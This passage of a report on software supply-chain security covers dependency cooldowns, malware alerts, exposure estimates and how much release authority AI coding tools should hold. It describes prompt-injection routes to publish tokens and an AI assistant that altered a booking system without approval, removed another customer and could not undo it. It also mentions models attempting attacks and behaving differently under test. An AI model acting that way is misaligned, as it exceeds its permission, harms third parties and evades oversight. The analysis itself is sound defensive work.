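Users can protect themselves by refusing any version less than a few days old, a practice called a dependency cooldown. Most package managers for JavaScript and Python now offer one. npm added it in February 2026, and pip, Python's standard installer, has had a convenient form since April. Dependabot has waited three days by default since July. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* quotes GitHub as saying it chose three days because most attacks are over sooner.

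A three-day wait would have outlasted several of the year's attacks. Cline's bad release lasted about eight hours, and PyPI removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx (2026) gives the exposure in March as 2 hours 32 minutes for LiteLLM and 3 hours 42 minutes for Telnyx, another package that attackers poisoned.

It would not have stopped slower campaigns. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Reports of the campaign appeared in October 2026. The XZ back door also stayed public for about five weeks.

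Waiting works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. Trend Micro explains that the LiteLLM malware drew attention because a bug in it kept starting copies of a program until the machine crashed. If every user had been waiting, none of their machines would have crashed during those three days. Researchers and automated scanners would still have examined the package, but better-written malware might have escaped them.

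An AI coding tool with command access can turn off the wait, just as it can override npm 12's defaults. PyPI's report shows a command option that sets the wait to zero for a single installation, which is useful for an urgent fix.

### Alerts, withdrawal and revocation

Axios and LiteLLM had releases on the registry with no matching GitHub releases, and a simple program could watch for this kind of mismatch. Whenever the registry lists a new version, the program can look for a matching tag and a successful pipeline run, and alert the maintainers if either is missing. This would catch someone who publishes from their own machine with a stolen token. It would not have caught GHAPPIER, which came from the project's normal pipeline. For such cases, the program could also report every release to all the maintainers, since one of them may know that nobody planned it.

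GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) describes an optional alert for projects that depend on a version known to be malicious. The alert relies on someone having published an advisory. According to Infosecurity Magazine, nobody had published one by the time of CloudSEK's report on GHAPPIER, 11 days after the attack.

PyPI can quarantine a project, which means it no longer offers the project for installation (PyPI, 2025). Quarantine is fast and doesn't require a decision about each file, but it also makes safe versions unavailable. Reports from trusted researchers can trigger it automatically, though this isn't always faster than manual quarantine. In March, the automatic quarantine of Telnyx came 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for the manual quarantine of LiteLLM.

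Withdrawal prevents new installations but doesn't clean machines that already have the malware. GHAPPIER's servers were still responding five days after the bad version was withdrawn. CloudSEK advised users to search their lock files, which record exact package versions, and to treat any mention of that version as a sign of possible infection.

The maintainer also has to cut off the attacker's access, or another bad version may follow. If the attacker has a stored token, the maintainer has to revoke it and, as Cline learned, test that it no longer works. Trusted publishing has no stored token to revoke, so the maintainer should delete its configuration on npm and restore it only when the pipeline is clean. A compromised signing key also has to be replaced, which can inconvenience users. OpenAI's customers, for example, had to update their Mac applications twice.

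### Estimating how many machines are exposed

Cline's bad release had about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, or 500 an hour. If r is the hourly rate and T is the number of hours until withdrawal, the number of downloads is roughly

D = r × T

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of LiteLLM's poisoned versions in 2 hours 32 minutes. That is about 47,000 an hour, or 94 times Cline's rate.

| Time until withdrawal | Downloads at Cline's rate | Downloads at LiteLLM's rate |
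|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 42 | 3,900 |
| 36 minutes | 300 | 28,000 |
| 1 hour | 500 | 47,000 |
| 8 hours | 4,000 | 376,000 |

LiteLLM was downloaded about as many times in five minutes as Cline was in eight hours. For a package that popular, even a person who responds within an hour is too late to prevent many downloads, so checks that hold a version back before anyone can install it are much more useful than a fast response.

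The estimate is based on a steady download rate. Cline's release appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, so downloads may have been slower at first, in which case an early withdrawal would have protected even more people than the table shows. The estimate also counts each download as one exposed machine. But one pipeline may download a package many times, scanners download packages to inspect them, and some installers skip the script that carried Cline's unwanted program, so the number of affected machines was probably below 4,000.

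A waiting period changes the sum. Suppose a share f of downloads comes from users who wait W hours, and their waiting doesn't delay the discovery:

D = r × [(1 − f) × T + f × max(0, T − W)]

If 60% of Cline's downloads had come from users with a three-day wait, the total would have fallen from 4,000 to 1,600. For malware that stays undetected for five weeks, the same wait would prevent only about 5% of downloads.

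Lock files offer similar protection, because a project that uses one keeps its existing dependency versions until someone updates the file. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version.

### When the release is an urgent fix

Any delay that holds back malware can also hold back a security fix. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a three-day delay gives them three more days to attack anyone who waits. Dependabot therefore opens security updates immediately, and PyPI recommends combining a waiting period with a scanner for known flaws. Only a version named in a published security advisory should be exempt from the delay, because attackers would label malware a security fix if the label were enough to qualify.

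npm's scan is a small price by comparison, at five to 15 minutes. Staged publishing can take much longer if the only person who can approve is asleep. Another npm rule could get in the way as well. Since June, GitHub has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code. This gives the real owner time to notice a takeover, but a maintainer who has lost a phone can't release anything for three days. InfoQ (2026) reports that programmers disputed the choice of 72 hours as soon as GitHub announced it, with one pointing out that maintainers travel.

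A project can reduce the delay by letting at least two people in different time zones approve releases, each with a spare passkey. It shouldn't save time by relaxing the approval rule, as LiteLLM did before its October attack, or by skipping the contents check. A security fix is often only a few lines long, so comparing it with the previous version should take minutes.

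## How much authority should an AI tool have?

If a security fix is urgent and nobody who can approve it is awake, a maintainer may want to let the AI coding tool release it without approval. People who write rules for these tools disagree about whether a project should ever allow that. Some treat the tool as an unknown outside contributor, who may propose changes but never release them. Others would widen its rights as it builds up a good record, as a company does with a new employee. Some are more permissive and would let the tool release software by itself wherever automated checks are good enough, because they think people can't keep up.

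### The tool as an outside contributor

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, follow a version of the outsider view. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, says that a tool that finds a bug should also write a fix, test it and commit it with a full description. The tool must then leave the result for a person to review, since "the assistant must never send anything itself".

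These rules don't reflect opposition to AI-written code. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, credited AI fixes with much of a recent update.

The strength of this view is that nobody has to predict the tool's behaviour. The same limit applies whether an outsider has steered the tool or the tool has overstepped on its own. Open-source projects also have long experience of handling code from strangers, so they need few new procedures. The drawback is that reviewers have to deal with every proposal.

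A project that only lets an AI tool propose changes still has to check what a proposal can trigger. The TanStack attacker needed only an outsider's right to open a pull request to get malicious versions published.

### Rights that grow with a record

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends letting the autonomy of AI agents in cyber defence grow "only as confidence and assurance measures mature", as quoted in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. The agency also advises that people should still approve high-impact actions.

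Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, turn this idea into a scheme with numbers. They consider a company that runs a web service and often releases new versions, first to a small share of users and then to everyone.

| Tier | What the tool may do | What it needs to move up |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Make recommendations | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions |
| T1 | Act after a person approves | 90% agreement with the approvers over 50 actions |
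| T2 | Act alone within narrow limits, such as withdrawing a trial version that serves at most 20% of traffic | 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments |
| T3 | Act alone, with continuous audit and a switch to stop it | – |

At every tier, a separate program compares the tool's proposed action with written rules. One rule might allow the tool to withdraw a trial version if its stated confidence is above 0.8. Other rules, such as a ban on deploying software with a known critical flaw, have no exceptions, however confident the tool is.

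The argument for such a scheme is that it lets people focus on the decisions that need their attention. A tool that has handled hundreds of routine cases well probably needs less supervision for the next one. Maintainers also won't learn how a tool would use its rights if they never give it any.

Baqar and colleagues offer weak evidence. They describe an eight-week trial on one web service, but call the results "production-like but anonymized/simulated". Their table shows the time from a change to its release falling from 4.8 hours to 3.6, while the accompanying text says it fell from 5.2 to 3.4. The table also lists one blocked policy violation, while the text lists none.

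The trial also seems to have promoted the tool on a fixed schedule, with two weeks at T0, two at T1 and four at T2. People overrode 13–14% of the tool's decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the 90% agreement required for T2, unless agreement was higher when the tool was promoted. The tool never reached T3, and nobody tried to attack it.

### Releasing without a person

The argument for letting an AI tool release software without human approval starts with speed. Attacks such as those on TanStack and keyv unfold in minutes or hours. AI tools are also finding many flaws. According to Tom's Hardware, Firefox fixed 423 security bugs in one April release, and Chrome fixed 1,072 in June. An attacker with a similar tool could find some of the same flaws, so users remain exposed while a fix waits for approval.

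Advocates of automatic release can also point out that many changes already get no human review, including about a third of those at the company He and colleagues studied. If the tests, the scanners and a clean rebuild all pass, approval from a maintainer who hasn't read the code may only delay the release by hours.

Several works support part of this position. The semantic-release documentation recommends a release process without direct human involvement, though people may still decide what to merge. At T3, Baqar and colleagues would let the tool extend a new version to all users. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide to limiting the damage from prompt injection, includes a hypothetical coding agent that changes a company's production systems with as little human intervention as possible, on the condition that it does not process untrustworthy data.

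None of these works argues that an AI tool should write, merge and publish a package on a public registry with no person involved. Baqar and colleagues, like Meta, discuss systems that a company runs itself and can usually repair, whereas a package runs on other people's machines.

The speed argument also has a weakness, because removing the person from a release speeds up malicious changes as well as legitimate fixes. The attacks on TanStack and keyv were fast partly because the projects' releases were automatic.

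### What a good record predicts

The three views differ partly over whether past behaviour is a good guide to behaviour under attack. Even in ordinary conditions, a short record shows less than it seems to. If a tool breaks a rule in a proportion p of deployments, its chance of completing n deployments without a violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tool that breaks a rule in 1% of deployments would have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing the 100 deployments in Baqar and colleagues' final test without a violation. To be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below p, a project needs about 3/p deployments with no violations. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000, or 82 years of daily releases.

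The calculation also depends on future deployments resembling past ones. An attacker looks for a situation the record doesn't cover. Jia Tan did about two years of useful work on XZ Utils before adding the back door, so this problem isn't limited to AI. Astra had few serious flags in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, but it often attempted attacks in AISI's very different scenarios.

An AI tool differs from a new employee in other ways too. Its supplier can replace the model overnight, and the old model's record is then weak evidence of how the new one will behave. Many projects also use the same model, so an outsider who finds wording that misleads it at one project can try that wording at all the others.

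Researchers can put a tool in the same situation hundreds of times, which they can't do with an employee. Baqar and colleagues suggest replaying at least 100 past incidents and deliberately causing faults, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends adversarial testing. Decisions to give a tool more authority would be more reliable if they depended on such tests and if each new model had to qualify for its permissions again. But Souly and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently when it identifies a situation as a test.

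A tool's track record is more useful for judging routine competence. If its last 200 fixes to the date library worked, a maintainer can reasonably spend less time looking for ordinary bugs in the next one, but that isn't a good reason to give the tool a publish token.

### What a person's approval adds

Approval adds information only if the approver treats good and bad releases differently. Let g be the share of good releases that a person approves and b the share of bad ones. By Bayes' rule,

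odds that an approved release is bad = odds before approval × b/g

Suppose one release in 1,000 is bad. Someone who approves everything only adds delay, because one in 1,000 approved releases will still be bad. If they instead approve 99% of good releases and 20% of bad ones, that falls to about one in 5,000.

How low b can go depends on what information the approver has that the automated checks don't use. A maintainer may know that nobody planned a release today, or may find it odd that a leap-year fix adds a dependency. The approver also has to be a separate person. In AISI's simulation, a program gave Astra the same reply to every request, and at LiteLLM the attacker used a stolen token to supply the approval.

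People can't read all the code, as advocates of automatic release rightly say, but approving a release is a smaller job. One approval may cover hundreds of changes that other people and programs have already examined. With a short report on what differs from the previous version, the decision can take minutes.

The Linux kernel also shows that a project can use AI review heavily and still require human approval. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that developers run several leading models on each proposed change, partly to filter out the models' false claims. A person must still vouch for every change, even though the 7.3 development cycle had a record 18,533 of them. Most projects have far fewer people who can vouch for changes.

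### Whether the harm can be undone

There is least disagreement over actions that are easy to reverse, such as withdrawing a trial version, which is the example Baqar and colleagues give for T2. If the tool withdraws a healthy version by mistake, the company can restore it, and users have the old version in the meantime.

A tool with write access can also do things it can't undo, even on a trivial task. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. Although no hostile text seems to have been involved, the assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, removed another customer from a waiting list, and then couldn't reverse what it had done. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) links the case to specification gaming, in which a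 system technically achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

In the date library, a maintainer can close a pull request, revert a commit or reject a version in npm's queue. But nobody can fully undo the harm from a malicious version that users have already installed, so publishing is a sensible point at which to require human approval.

The best argument for automatic release is that delay can cause permanent harm too, since an attacker may break into a user's machine while a fix waits for approval. But a tool could remove most of the delay without publishing anything, by writing the fix, running the tests and queuing the finished version before the approver wakes up. A project could also let the tool block a release by itself, because a mistaken block causes a delay, while a mistaken release can compromise users' machines.

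### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule offers a simpler test than any of the three general views. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an AI agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties must work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. The rule is based partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta", his name for a similar combination of dangers. The reasoning is that an injected instruction has to reach the agent, gain access to something valuable and then have an effect, so removing any one of the properties stops the attack.

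An agent may also switch between combinations. For example, it could read the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems.

The rule leads to different arrangements for three common jobs in a software project.

| Tool | Untrustworthy input | Sensitive access | Changes or outside communication | How to satisfy the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
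| Issue sorter | Yes, because anyone can open an issue | Remove | Yes, it replies in public | Give it no secrets and no route to the release job |
| Dependency updater | Yes, it reads other projects' code and release notes | Remove | Yes, it opens pull requests | Run tests without secrets, and let someone else merge |
| Release assistant | Remove | Yes, it can publish | Yes | Let it read only material from trusted authors, or have a person approve each release |

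A project can easily miscount the properties Meta counts. Cline's issue sorter seemed to lack sensitive access, but the shared cache provided a route to the publish tokens. Meta counts the properties within a single session, but files altered during a session can remain after it ends. Anything written by a session that has read strangers' text should therefore count as untrustworthy input for the next one, as it would under Biba's rules.

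A dependency updater has a similar problem if the project merges small updates automatically and publishes after every merge. The tool only opens pull requests, but each one can lead to a release. If the project's code is private, the updater also has sensitive access, and Meta's rule would require supervision.

The release assistant is the hardest to set up safely because, to write release notes, it has to read the titles and descriptions of pull requests, many of them by strangers. Meta's hypothetical coding agent avoids this problem by filtering its data by author, but in an open-source project that could exclude much of what the notes should cover. A project could instead have the AI tool draft the notes in a session with no credentials, and leave publishing to an ordinary program that the model can't direct.

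Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. This gap matters for releases because an assistant that reads only trusted text satisfies the rule even if it can publish anything. The rule wouldn't stop it from releasing the wrong version or one that nobody requested.

The PyPI incident also casts doubt on one of Meta's examples. Meta suggests that someone who injects an instruction can't do meaningful harm through an agent that takes untrustworthy input and communicates with the outside but has no sensitive access. Mythos 5 needed only an internet connection to publish malware, and an outsider who steered a tool with the same connection might be able to do the same.

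OpenAI's security advice for businesses sets a broader requirement: limits on an agent's actions "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". A project can use the Rule of Two to find dangerous combinations of access, but it still has to limit what the tool could do even when there is no attacker.

### Who answers for the tool's work

Every contributor to the Linux kernel adds a "Signed-off-by" line to each change to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's documentation forbids AI tools from adding this line because only a person can legally certify this. The person who submits AI-written code must review all of it and take full responsibility for it.

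A sign-off is a line of text meant to identify the person responsible for the change. Despite its name, it isn't a digital signature, so anyone can type it, including an AI tool that ignores the rule.

The rule grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a person must be accountable for every change, that purely machine-generated submissions weren't welcome, and that contributors should disclose their use of AI tools. Contributors had to disclose this in an "Assisted-by" line, which at first named the tool and the model.

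The disclosure rule didn't last. In July 2026, Corbet circulated a colleague's proposal to shorten the disclosure line to "LLM", on the grounds that naming models gave their makers free advertising (*coding-assistants*, 2026). He mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the lines before accepting changes. *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (Linux Stans, 2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the 7.3 cycle, about 10%, carried the line. One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models.

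On 8 October, the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement, and by early November it was gone from the published rules. Torvalds argued that what matters is whether contributors understand their code, whichever tools they use. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, objected that the project still needed to set expectations about AI. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* explains that contributors would remain fully responsible for their submissions.

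Removing the line makes it harder to find AI-written changes after an incident, but a search that missed most of them would have been misleading anyway. The sign-off is more likely to work because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting how they wrote the code.

A project could apply the same principle to releases by making a named person responsible for each one. Technical controls only partly enforce this. SLSA requires human reviewers to approve changes to the source, but not the decision to publish, and npm can't distinguish a maintainer from an AI tool that uses the maintainer's login and second proof of identity. A project therefore needs its own rule that an AI tool never uses a person's account. Such a rule would have barred LiteLLM from giving its agents a token belonging to the organisation's owner.

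Someone also needs to be responsible for the tool's account. LWN's *Leading items* (2026) reports that an AI bot apparently flamed an open-source maintainer in public. A maintainer can block such an account, but if nobody is responsible for it, nobody can explain what happened or prevent a repeat.

Naming a person responsible for an AI tool doesn't prevent harm by itself. Someone who approves dozens of AI-written changes a day may accept the blame for mistakes without having time to find them. The threat of dismissal or prosecution may deter a dishonest employee, but it doesn't deter a language model in the same way. The responsible person should therefore also be able to restrict the tool's permissions, read its logs and stop it.

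### What governments advise

Government advice also treats accountability as a security problem. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cyber security centre and one of the six, says the guidance covers both attacks on AI agents and risks from the agents' own behaviour. That makes it broader than Meta's rule.

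The guidance sorts the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It concludes, as quoted by ASIS International (a professional association for security managers), that these risks interact and become harder to predict and contain as agents gain authority. More autonomy also "amplifies the impact of design flaws, misconfigurations" and similar faults.

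The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents in stages, limit them to low-risk tasks, strictly control their privileges and maintain human oversight. This combines the outsider view with the graded one, since an agent may gain rights over time, but only within work that couldn't do much harm.

The guidance is for organisations in general, so a software project has to decide which of its tasks are low-risk. Fixing the date library's documentation probably is, but publishing a package that thousands of other programs install automatically is not, even if the upload is simple.

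### Five grants of authority

For most projects, a reasonable policy is to let the tool propose changes from the start and to grant further rights according to how much harm it could do with them. A tool with a good record could merge routine changes, provided that a merge doesn't trigger a release. It could also queue finished versions for release, but a person should still approve every production release, including urgent ones.

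The table is for projects that grant each right separately. If a merge automatically starts a release, the publishing row also applies to merging. E marks an entry based on evidence from an incident, an experiment or a documented feature, and J marks a judgement.

| Right | Worst single act it permits | Can anyone reverse it? | Checks to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Exposing a password or private code where outsiders can see it (E) | Partly: owners can replace a password, but can't recall copies of code (E) | Keep secrets out of the tool's reach and restrict its network access (J) |
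| Propose | Opening a pull request that runs harmful code in a workflow and poisons a later release (E) | Partly: closing the request doesn't remove altered files from a cache (E) | Keep release jobs away from shared caches (E); run proposed code without secrets (J) |
| Merge | Adding a back door to the main branch (E) | Yes, until a release or another user picks up the code (J) | Two human reviewers for sensitive files, including workflows; automatic merging only for routine changes that don't start a release (J) |
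| Stage | Queueing a malicious version that a hurried maintainer then approves (J) | Yes, a maintainer can reject it before approval (E) | A comparison with a clean build and the previous version; approval by a person on a device without AI tools (J) |
| Publish | Sending malware to everyone who installs the new version (E) | No: withdrawal prevents new installations but doesn't repair infected machines (E) | Don't grant it for production versions; for test versions, use a separate package name and credentials (J) |
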